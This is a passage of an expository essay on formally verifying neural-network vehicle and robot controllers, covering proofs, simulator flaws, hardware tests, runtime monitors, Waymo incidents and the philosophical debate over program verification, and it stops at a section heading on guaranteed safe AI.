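The organisers of ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods, set a challenge about automated driving and supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) responds with a mathematical model of two cars in a single straight lane.

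In the model, the car ahead can brake or accelerate at any moment, within its physical limits. The controller makes a decision at least once every T seconds, and the controlled car's braking strength may vary over time. The controller receives both cars' exact positions and speeds.

The worst the car ahead can do is brake as hard as possible. The controlled car can still avoid a crash if

x₁ + v₁²/2b + L < x₂ + v₂²/2B

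where x₁ and v₁ are its position and speed, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. B is the hardest braking that the car ahead can manage, and b is the braking that the controlled car can always count on. The two sides compare where the cars would come to rest if both braked now.

If the controlled car does anything other than brake, this inequality must still hold at its next decision. Accelerating at a for T seconds therefore requires an extra gap of

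(1 + a/b) · (v₁T + aT²/2)

The second bracket is the distance the car travels before it can react, and the a/b term allows for the longer stopping distance from its new speed. A separate rule covers a car that would stop before its next decision.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, each is 5 m long, T is 1 s and both can brake at 5 m/s². Measured from front bumper to front bumper, the controlled car needs a gap of more than 35 m to keep its speed and more than 70 m to accelerate at 5 m/s². If its guaranteed braking were only 4 m/s², it would need 57.5 m to keep its speed.

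Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. They proved that if a car starts in a state satisfying the inequality and always follows these rules, it never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. A second theorem covers the case where the other car is behind and the controlled car avoids a collision by accelerating.

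### What the network has to satisfy

The theorem is about the rules and doesn't mention a network. The network in the challenge gives scores to three actions (brake, keep speed and accelerate), and the surrounding software carries out the one with the highest score. Braking is allowed in every state that satisfies the inequality, so the network can break the rules only by choosing one of the other two actions when the gap is too small. Prebet and colleagues proved that the collision guarantee applies to any network that meets this condition:

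for every state that satisfies the inequality, the network chooses an action that the rules permit

This reduces a question about an endless drive to a question about one run of the network. Most network verifiers can't handle the squared speeds in that question, so the researchers used NCubeV, which two of them had helped to develop. If the condition fails, NCubeV can list every region of inputs where it fails. A listed region doesn't necessarily lead to a crash, but it contains states in which the network's choice could leave the car unable to stop in time if the car ahead then braked as hard as it could.

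Before they could verify anything, Prebet and colleagues discovered that the networks supplied with the challenge didn't perform the actions in the specification. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a low-level controller then moves the car's speed towards the target. If a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s "brakes", its target drops to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to those networks, so the researchers changed the settings and trained their own.

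### Two networks with clean records

Their first network had two layers of 256 neurons. It completed 1,000 runs in the simulator's ordinary traffic without a crash, according to slides that Prebet and colleagues presented in June 2025. By the 3/n rule, its crash rate in such runs is probably below 0.3%.

NCubeV took 3.6 hours to analyse the network and returned 14,917 regions where the condition fails. Simulations that started from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the simulations produced 3,593.

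The researchers also repeated the 1,000-run test under more difficult conditions, with the car ahead braking hard and the controlled car's brakes at their guaranteed minimum. They tested the network alone, with a monitor, and with a filter, both based on the proved rules. The monitor replaces any forbidden action with braking, while the filter chooses the permitted action with the highest score. Every run started in a state from which the car could still avoid a crash.

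| | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Average reward | Crashes with hard braking ahead | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0 of 1,000 | 17.63 | 996 of 1,000 | 5.44 |
| With monitor | 0 of 1,000 | 16.72 | 0 of 1,000 | 16.47 |
| With filter | 0 of 1,000 | 17.63 | 0 of 1,000 | 16.47 |

Prebet and colleagues trace the 996 crashes to the training conditions. The simulated traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which its inventors designed to study congestion, and its cars rarely brake sharply. The simulator also always gives the controlled car full braking power. The 0.3% limit was a correct inference about those conditions, but it did not apply to a road where someone stops suddenly.

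They trained a second network to deal with this. At each decision, the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the starting states satisfied the inequality. Both cars could always brake at 5 m/s². The new network had only two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size.

This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with the car ahead braking hard, but NCubeV found 11,059 regions where the network broke the rules. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard.

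The trials most likely missed these failures because of where they started. According to Prebet and colleagues, the simulator seems to begin its runs in a small subset of the states that the specification allows, while the verifier examined all of them. The crashes therefore refute the claim that this network is safe from every state in which braking would still work, but the 1,000 clean runs are still good evidence that it is safe from the simulator's usual starting states. To make that narrower claim, a developer would have to show that neither the car's own driving nor the actions of other drivers ever put it in the other states.

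The number of regions is a poor way to compare the two networks, because the analysis covered two cars for the first network and up to five for the second. The number also depends on how the verifier divides up the inputs. The crash counts are not crash rates, because the researchers searched for starting states that would cause problems.

### Crashes that vanish with finer time steps

Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with hard braking ahead, the car still crashed when the researchers replaced the network's choices with an emergency stop. Under the theorem, braking should have prevented a crash from all of those states.

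The fault was in the simulator's use of the forward Euler rule, which leaves out the slowing of a braking car within each time step and so moves it slightly too far. Over a complete stop from speed v, with steps of length Δt, the excess adds up to

v · Δt / 2

At ten steps per second, the simulated car braking from 30 m/s stops 1.5 m too far forward. A car ahead that brakes from 10 m/s stops 0.5 m too far forward, so the gap between them is 1 m too small. If the cars should have stopped 0.6 m apart, the simulator reports a crash. At 100 steps per second, the gap is only 0.1 m too small, and the simulator reports no crash.

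Prebet and colleagues call these events "Euler crashes". When they used finer steps, nearly all the crashes caused by the network's own decisions remained, so the main finding stands. But the false crashes also affect how to read the zeros in the table. The monitor can only brake, so a monitored car that started in one of those 221 states would presumably have crashed in the simulator too. The theorem covers continuous motion, so the zeros from the coarse simulation are only observed counts. At speeds up to 40 m/s and ten steps per second, requiring an extra 2 m of gap would compensate for the error.

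When a model and a simulator disagree, either could be wrong about the real car. Prebet and colleagues sided with their model because it matched the written specification, and they acknowledge that a specification won't always exist. If a real car's "brake" command did lower a target speed, the simulator would have been right and the proof would have needed a different model. Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. This conclusion applies to one simulator and is based on two networks in a single lane, with no physical car involved. The analysis with up to five cars also assumed that each additional car was driving faster than the one behind it.

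### A racing car that steers by laser

The other study did use a physical car, a one-tenth-scale racing model. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer it round a right-angled turn in a hallway. A fixed throttle limited the car to about 2.4 m/s, and the network set the steering angle ten times a second.

The car's only sensor was a laser scanner, which sent out 1,081 rays in a fan and measured the distance each one travelled before hitting something, up to 5 m. The verifier couldn't handle that many inputs, so most of the networks received only 21 of these distances.

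To verify the closed loop, the researchers needed a model of the scanner as well as the car. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the scanner should report

distance = d / cos φ

For a car 0.75 m from a wall, a ray at 80° should give 4.32 m and a ray at 81° should give 4.79 m, so one degree of uncertainty in the car's heading can change a reading by almost half a metre. Near a corner, the same uncertainty may also mean that the ray could hit more than one wall. The verifier then has to follow each possibility separately, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays.

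The goal was to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to get round the turn and about halfway along the next stretch. The verifier, Verisig, split the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide, and into narrower ones if the proof failed. For the controllers that passed, each piece took between 1.1 and 6.4 hours on average. Verisig spent about a tenth of that time on the networks and the rest on the car and the scanner.

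The researchers trained 12 controllers with 21 rays, three for each combination of training algorithm (DDPG or its successor TD3) and network size (64 or 128 neurons in each of two layers). They also tried four networks with more rays. One of these, with 41 rays, came close to passing, but the verifier didn't finish two of its 100 pieces.

### Ten runs in each hallway

Each of the 12 controllers then drove the real car ten times in the original hallway and ten times after the researchers covered most of the hallway's reflective surfaces. Some published results differ from those in the preprint, which Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) released under the same title. The preprint lists seven of the 12 controllers as verified, and the published version lists ten.

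| Controller | Verified in preprint | Verified in published version | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64, no. 3 | No | No | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 1 | No | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 2 | No | Yes | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 3 | No | No | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 8 | 9 |
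| TD3, 64, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64, no. 3 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 5 (preprint: 9) |
| TD3, 128, no. 3 | No | Yes | 9 | 9 |

The seven verified controllers in the preprint crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and 23 of 70 with them uncovered. The ten in the published version crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and 36 of 100 with them uncovered. In both versions, covering the surfaces prevented roughly three-quarters of the crashes.

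The researchers could tell which assumption had failed because they changed one feature of the hallway and kept the car and the controllers the same. When a laser ray glances off a shiny surface, it doesn't return to the scanner, which then reports open space where there is a wall. The model did not include such readings. A few reflections remained even with most surfaces covered, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in that setup to them.

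They also tested this explanation in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the corner. Four controllers that had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten uncovered hallway runs were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs. The simulation overestimated how safe the weakest controller was, but the four ranked in much the same order as in the hallway.

Verification did not reliably predict which controllers would be safe with the surfaces uncovered. Two verified controllers were safe in only 0 and 2 of their ten uncovered runs. A controller that failed verification in both the preprint and the published version was safe in eight, as was another that is unverified only in the preprint. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as "strongly correlated" with safe performance in the covered hallway. But the two controllers that never passed had just one crash in 20 runs there,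 so the table shows only that most of the controllers drove well when the hallway resembled the model. The training algorithm was a better predictor. In the published figures, controllers trained with DDPG had 38 crashes in 60 uncovered runs, while those trained with TD3 had 10 in 60.

The physical test was also easier to meet than the property in the proof. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, so a car that came within 10 cm of one would have violated the proved property and still counted as safe.

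Ten runs are too few to rank individual controllers. Reliably distinguishing a 10% crash rate from a 20% one would take about 200 runs of each controller. The verifier is also old, and a faster one might have proved all 12 controllers safe with many more rays. But it would have used the same model of the scanner, and the cars would still have crashed.

### Putting the sensor faults into the model

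Ivanov and colleagues tried and failed to train a controller that could tolerate missing rays. Three years later, in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues used recordings of 115 of the physical runs to model the faults. They estimated where the car had been at each moment and marked every ray whose reading differed too much from the ideal one. They then trained a neural network to predict, from the car's position and the ideal scan, which rays would fail. The model replaces the readings of those rays with the maximum range.

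The version they used for verification predicted every ray in a scan correctly 87% of the time. They added it to the simulator and compared each controller's record there with its record in the uncovered hallway, using the preprint's figure for the disputed controller. For 11 of the 12 controllers, the shares of safe runs in simulation and in the hallway were within 30 percentage points of each other. For the other controller, the share was 88% in simulation and 40% in the hallway. They had used all the recordings for training, so none were left for an independent test.

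Waite and colleagues then trained a second network, a denoiser, to turn a faulty scan back into an ideal one before it reached the controller. They proved that, with the denoiser, one of the TD3 controllers gets the car round the turn despite the modelled faults. The verifier had to split the 20 cm starting range into 8,236 pieces. Each piece took about three hours, so running them one after another would take 2.8 years.

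This proof replaces the assumption of a perfect scanner with the assumption that rays fail exactly where the fault model predicts. In about one scan in eight, the prediction was wrong for at least one ray, and a single bad ray can change the steering considerably. On some recorded scans, the modelled faults led to a steering command that differed from the real one by the full 30 degrees available. Waite and colleagues left a test on the physical car to future work.

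For a similar car, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the perception error without predicting individual faults. It divides the car's states into nine regions and calculates a separate error bound for each region from 2,000 recorded trajectories. The proof can then allow for any error within the bounds, but the bounds hold only with a stated probability.

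### Verified controllers on newer hardware

More recent hardware tests have also conflicted with the verification results. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (October 2026), Cao, Curcio and colleagues trained very small networks to control a quadrotor and a pole balanced on a cart. They used the statistical verification method that Curcio and colleagues had published in August.

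The study compared a plain network, which issues all the commands by itself, with a combined design, in which the network only adds corrections to the commands of a fixed linear controller. For the quadrotor, each design was trained with five sizes of network, at both 50 and 100 decisions per second. The combined design passed verification in all ten cases and the plain network in seven. The combined design also flew better in the Gazebo simulator, which used a detailed model from the drone's manufacturer.

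On the real quadrotor, the plain network completed a course of waypoints, while the combined design crashed at both decision rates. The combined design had been certified, with 99% confidence, to fail in no more than 1% of simulated scenarios. If that limit applied to the real drone, crashes with both tested controllers would be very unlikely, unless the course took the drone outside the verified conditions. Cao and colleagues blame the linear part, which is calculated from an approximate model and doesn't adapt when the real drone behaves differently. In the August tests, too, the purely linear controller performed about as well as the learned ones in Gazebo but worse on the real drone.

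The result on the cart was similar but milder. The best controller of each design had passed verification, but the combined one oscillated slightly at 50 decisions per second and continuously at 100, while the plain network held the pole steady at both rates.

Both teams ran only controllers that had passed verification, so their hardware results can't show whether passing made a crash less likely. To find out, they would have to run some rejected controllers too, as Ivanov and colleagues did in the hallway, ideally more than ten times each.

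## Watching the assumptions during operation

A certificate issued before deployment gives no warning when one of its assumptions fails. The racing car's certificates were just as valid in the uncovered hallway, where the car kept hitting the walls, as in the covered one. An on-board program can give some warning by comparing the system's behavior with what the model permits.

### Testing the model against each measurement

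*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) monitors whether the latest change of state is one the model allows. This check can fail before the system violates the safety constraint or leaves the invariant. Monitoring the safety constraint itself is useless if the alarm sounds only when the car touches the obstacle. Monitoring the invariant is little better, because the proof doesn't cover a system that has left it.

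Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds m litres, and a controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. It may drain up to 1 litre per second, and must fill slowly enough that the level x can't pass m before the next decision. From the proved model they derive a formula over two successive measurements:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₋)/ε

x = x₋ + f·t

x₋ ≥ 0, x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

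where x₋ is the previous level, x is the current one and t is the time between them. Suppose that a 100-litre tank contains 99.5 litres, and the controller adds 0.2 litres per second for one second. The level should now be 99.7 litres. If the sensor reads 99.9, the second line is false and the monitor raises an alarm, although the tank hasn't overflowed. A valve may be faulty.

The exact test is whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one. Checking this directly would require searching through the controller's possible choices and solving differential equations while the machine is moving. Mitsch and Platzer do that work beforehand with KeYmaera X, the proof checker used for the highway rules. KeYmaera X reduces the test to arithmetic and proves that any two measurements that pass the arithmetic test fit the model.

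ModelPlex adds two other monitors. One checks each command against the proved control rules, as a safety filter does. The other, the prediction monitor, checks whether a command could lead to an unsafe state before the next decision if the plant deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generated executable controllers with verified monitors from such models and tested them on ordinary robot hardware. The monitors check whether the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the proofs do not establish.

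### When the alarm comes too late

The braking car's certificate assumes a deceleration of at least 8 m/s². If the car measures its speed every 0.1 s, the monitor's formula for full braking is

v ≤ v₋ − 8t + 0.1

until the car stops. The 0.1 m/s is a tolerance for two speed readings that may each be wrong by 0.05 m/s. On the wet road, where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², its speed falls from 20 to 19.6 m/s in the first step. The formula allows at most 19.3 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm after a tenth of a second of braking.

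By then the car is 28 m from the obstacle and needs 48 m to stop. The fallback controller can only apply full braking, which is already on, so the alarm, though correct, doesn't prevent the crash.

The monitor couldn't have raised the alarm earlier, because the car hadn't yet braked hard. A car can drive at a steady speed on a wet road for hours without producing any evidence about its maximum braking. A long period without alarms is therefore weak evidence for an assumption that the system rarely tests.

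The tolerance also hides small shortfalls. A car braking at 7.5 m/s² loses 0.75 m/s per step, and the monitor accepts any measured loss of at least 0.7 m/s. Comparing readings a second apart would reveal the shortfall, but the car covers about 16 m in that second. The measured loss over that interval would be at most 7.6 m/s, below the 7.9 m/s the monitor would require.

A margin can make up for the delay if the fallback is strong enough to overcome the deviation. Take the robot near the painted line, and suppose that its model allows a drift of up to 0.1 m/s. The robot is standing 5 cm from the line when the drift rises to 0.3 m/s. After 0.1 s it has moved 3 cm instead of the permitted 1 cm, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the fallback immediately backs away at 1 m/s, the robot stays on the right side of the line with 2 cm to spare. If the fallback takes another 0.1 s to start, the robot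 crosses by 1 cm. The required margin is

largest real drift × (time to detect + time to respond)

which is 6 cm in the slower case.

For the car, the margin has to cover the whole stopping distance on the worst road. A prediction monitor that allows for braking as weak as 4 m/s² would require a 60 m gap at 20 m/s. If the sensor sees only 40 m ahead, the car must drive at 16 m/s or less, because at 16 m/s it needs 8 m to react and 32 m to brake.

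Both calculations need a limit on how wrong the model can be. Mitsch and Platzer say that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model. Without a limit, their monitors can still detect a deviation when they take a measurement, but the fallback is only a best effort.

A monitor also depends on its sensors. If the wheels lock on a slippery road, a wheel speed sensor reads close to zero while the car slides, so the monitor would register the slide as effective braking.

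### Acting safely under several models

A car could find out about the road before it needs to stop by braking hard for a moment on a clear stretch. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a method with a proof. The developer prepares several candidate models beforehand, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The learned controller then repeats three steps:

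1. It discards every model that the latest measurements contradict.
2. It finds the commands that are safe under all the remaining models.
3. It chooses one of those commands, and may favour one whose result would rule out another model.

Suppose the candidate models for the car have braking decelerations of 8, 6 and 4 m/s², and the sensor sees 40 m ahead. The car must start at 16 m/s or less, the limit under the weakest braking. If a tenth of a second of hard braking slows it by 0.8 m/s, its deceleration is 8 m/s². This rules out the 6 and 4 m/s² models, so the car may then accelerate to 21.6 m/s.

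The theorem guarantees safety at all times, including during learning, if one candidate model is accurate and some command is always safe under every remaining candidate. The method never discards the accurate model, but the second condition can fail when different models require opposite actions. For example, with a lorry close behind, braking may be the only safe choice if the object ahead is a child, but unsafe if it is a plastic bag.

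In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. Fulton and Platzer's method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method based on a single model had 204. They designed the experiments so that the candidate models included the true one, so the result supports the theorem but provides no evidence about what happens when the true model is missing.

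If none of the candidate models is right, the measurements may contradict all of them. On snow that allows only 2 m/s², the test would rule out all three. That ought to raise an alarm, but the published algorithm would instead permit every command, because with no models left, no command can fail the safety check. The theorem assumes this case never occurs, so anyone who uses the method has to add a separate check for an empty list.

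A wrong model can also pass the test. If the true deceleration is 7 m/s², the car loses 0.7 m/s in the test, and with sensor error the reading could be 0.75. That reading is consistent with the 8 m/s² model but not with the other two. No monitor has raised an alarm, and the car may now drive at 21.6 m/s, a speed from which it actually needs 44 m to stop.

The theorem also holds only if the accurate model stays accurate. After a test on a dry stretch of road, the car has discarded the model it will need on a wet stretch. Fulton and Platzer kept the unknown factor constant within each episode of their experiments. For a task with several stages, they restored the full list of models at the start of each stage. A car could restore its full list whenever rain starts, if it is already driving slowly enough to be safe under every model on the list.

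### Inputs unlike the training data

The braking formula has no simple counterpart for a camera, because few models predict what the next image should contain. Developers therefore use statistical detectors, which score how far each input differs from the training data and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists eight barriers to running large AI models on robots, including failures from unfamiliar inputs and the slow drift of sensor calibration and clocks over a long deployment.

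Conformal prediction can set the detector's alarm threshold. If the detector raises an alarm only when an input scores higher than all 999 scores from ordinary operation, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000 for a new input exchangeable with those 999. At ten inputs per second, that still allows up to 36 false alarms an hour on average.

To guarantee an average of no more than one false alarm per 100 hours, the developer would need about 3.6 million exchangeable inputs. A hundred hours of video at the same rate contains that many frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the recording is equivalent to far fewer exchangeable inputs. Waiting for three high scores in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the alarm by another 0.2 s, or 4 m of travel at 20 m/s.

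There is no matching guarantee for misses, because the calibration data contain only familiar inputs and can't be used to estimate how often the detector will overlook unfamiliar ones. Testers can measure the miss rate for conditions they think of, but a detector that flags 95 of 100 foggy images may not flag any images of a flooded street.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 inputs in a million are unfamiliar, the detector catches 95 of them, and its false-alarm rate is one in 1,000. It will raise about 1,095 alarms, and about 1,000 of them will be false. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

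The hardest case is an undetected change in the data. Li and colleagues point out that safety monitors based on conformal prediction assume that operating data follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose a monitor predicts a car's clearance from obstacles to within 30 cm, with 95% confidence. After the data changed, it would still report the same margin and confidence level, but neither could be trusted.

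A change can escape detection because each input still looks ordinary. The false laser readings in the hallway looked like open space, and Waite and colleagues could identify them afterwards because they had worked out the car's position. Worn brakes don't change the camera images, so a detector that uses only images will miss the wear, but the braking monitor can catch it the next time the car brakes hard.

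Slow changes can escape a detector that the developer keeps recalibrating. If a distance sensor drifts by 1 cm a week and the developer resets the threshold every week using recent data, no reading will ever look unusual, even after a year, when the sensor is wrong by about half a metre. Comparing new readings with the original calibration data as well would expose the drift.

### What to do after an alarm

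The proof for the fallback controller is usually based on the same model that has just failed, so before relying on the controller, a developer has to show that it also works under the conditions that could have caused the alarm.

The mildest response is to continue with tighter limits. The car that detects weak braking can slow to 16 m/s, where the wet-road calculation still holds. This works if the monitor identifies what has changed, or if the new limits are safe for every plausible cause. An alarm from an image detector rarely identifies the cause, so the designer has less information for choosing new limits.

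Many proofs, including the one for the car near the wall, assume that standing still is always safe. That proof's model contains only a car and a wall, so it doesn't cover the case where the car stops in front of an ambulance.

Handing control to a person takes time, and the person may be busy. If they need five seconds to understand the situation, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time, so the controller has to keep the car safe until they take over. If the car stops to wait, the handover also carries the risks of stopping.

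### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

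Waymo (2026) gave its California regulator a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The company reported no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended service.

The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so dividing them by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate for dark signals. The filing counts stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once, although the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

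A stopped car could still be dangerous. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases.

Handing over to people didn't work well either. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported testimony from a March 2026 city hearing that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The company has about 70 remote assistants. With all 70 on duty and each request taking 30 seconds, the last car would have waited six minutes for an answer if all 829 had asked at once.

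Waymo did not make a zero-violation claim in either account, so the event doesn't refute one. The individual cars were within their design, since they could recognise a dark signal and cross the junction. The fleet was not, because it depended on assistants answering promptly, and the power cut left hundreds of cars needing help at once. A test of one car at one dark junction would have missed this. According to commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, which may be hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

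One of Waymo's remedies is an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It monitors the assumption that failed, and could help staff respond sooner than last time, when 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. Another remedy lets the company mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. That should shorten the queue, but Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so the company needs evidence that the cars cross safely without them.

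Water caused similar trouble in November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams during a storm because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that Waymo again paused its service.

### Withdrawing part of the claim

An alarm in one machine can be a reason to restrict all of them. If a monitor in one car shows that its model of wet roads is wrong, every car with the same model has the same error, including those on dry roads that haven't raised an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising a model whose monitor often reports violations. Until somebody has revised the model and repeated the proof, the developer should remove the affected conditions from the operating domain.

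A regulator can also do this. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and in a separate incident a car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries.

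These cars drove on when they should have stopped or turned away, which is the opposite of the mistake the cars made in the power cut. The problem was also known from the recall over construction zones, which followed cases of cars driving past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The department concluded that the cars were still a hazard despite the corrective measures.

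Waymo has temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, which is sensible if the cars there run the same software. In California the restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A developer can make such decisions faster by setting a rule in advance, for example that two confirmed failures of the same assumption suspend the affected part of the operating domain. Without such a rule, the people who decide whether an incident is serious enough to justify a suspension will be under pressure to keep the service running.

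## Deciding whether the guarantee is enough to deploy

Someone has to decide whether a proof about a model, supported by measurements and trials, is reason enough to switch on the real machine. Computer scientists argued in the 1980s about how much the proof can contribute to that decision, and AI researchers have been having much the same argument since 2024. Engineers who certify cars and aircraft have to make decisions while the question is unsettled, so they have developed ways of acting on incomplete evidence.

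### What a proof compares

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith (1985) concluded in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the station's program correct probably wouldn't have prevented the false alarm.

A proof of correctness compares a program, which sets out the steps, with a specification, which describes the required result. The designers write both using the same model of the world. If they leave the moon out of that model, it is missing from both the program and the specification, and the proof can still succeed. Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

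The specification can also fail to express what the people who wrote it want. In Smith's example, a program must find two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the specification is changed to rule out 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. A safety constraint has the same weakness, since a robot can satisfy a rule against hitting walls by never moving.

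Smith still thought such proofs useful, because writing one forces people to make their model explicit and often exposes mistakes. But he regarded a proof as insurance on top of experience in the field, and warned that a simulation can't replace that experience, because it too tests the program against the model.

### Fetzer and the replies

In *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a computer, which is a physical process. He wrote that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

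One of his targets was C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification. Hoare had written that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text, by deduction alone, which sounds like a claim about physical machines. But in another passage, reproduced in Rapaport's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), Hoare promises "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which makes the promise conditional on the hardware.

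By 1990, Fetzer and his critics disagreed about verification much less than their tone suggested. Ten researchers had accused him of attacking a straw man in a letter headed *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They wrote that nobody in the field was seeking an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that he didn't consider verification useless, and objected only to pursuing it in the belief that it guarantees performance. His later summary (Fetzer, 1990) presented the issue as how confident people need to be in a system, and added that they can't know how it will perform without testing it.

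*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) gives the most useful account of the replies. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. John Dobson and Brian Randell held that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error can't occur. Barwise saw program verification as ordinary applied mathematics. Its theorems hold for the model, and correspond to facts about the machine if the model fits closely enough. He thought models of computers fit better than most, because people build computers and understand how they work.

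That last point supports claims about learned controllers less than claims about processors. Manufacturers design logic gates to match a simple model and can discard those that don't, but nobody builds roads to match the braking model of a particular car. Fetzer's objection therefore has little practical force against claims about arithmetic on a chip, but considerable force against claims about how tyres behave on a road.

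A conditional guarantee is still worth having. If the proof for the braking car is correct, a crash on a dry road with working brakes and sensors can't come from a bad decision by the network. Engineers also learn from the proof that they need to measure the deceleration, the delay and the sensor error.

The seL4 operating-system kernel shows how proof and testing fit together. Its developers have verified all its functions, but according to Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, they still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the timing, and whether the interface is what they intended. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. He also explains that testing alone isn't enough, because a computer system can be like a car that drives beautifully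 but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### A chip sold as verified

The Viper microprocessor shows how a conditional result can turn into an unconditional claim. The UK Ministry of Defence designed it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants, and its makers sold it as a verified chip. Cohn, who had done the proofs, described what they covered in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989).

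The completed proof related two abstract descriptions of the chip. Both used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not establish that the arithmetic was right. A more detailed proof that did cover the arithmetic was unfinished. Neither proof covered electrical effects or circuit layout.

Cohn also found mistakes in the descriptions, though apparently not in the finished chips. The manufacturer seems to have worked from different design documents, so an error in the verified description didn't carry over to the chips. For the same reason, a correct description would have been weak evidence that the chips were correct.

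A theorem's conditions appear in the "if" part of its formal statement, but as Cohn noted, they can easily be left out of advertising. Anyone judging a zero-violation claim should therefore ask for the theorem as well as the summary.

Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" (quoted by the blogger egdaylight).

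### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

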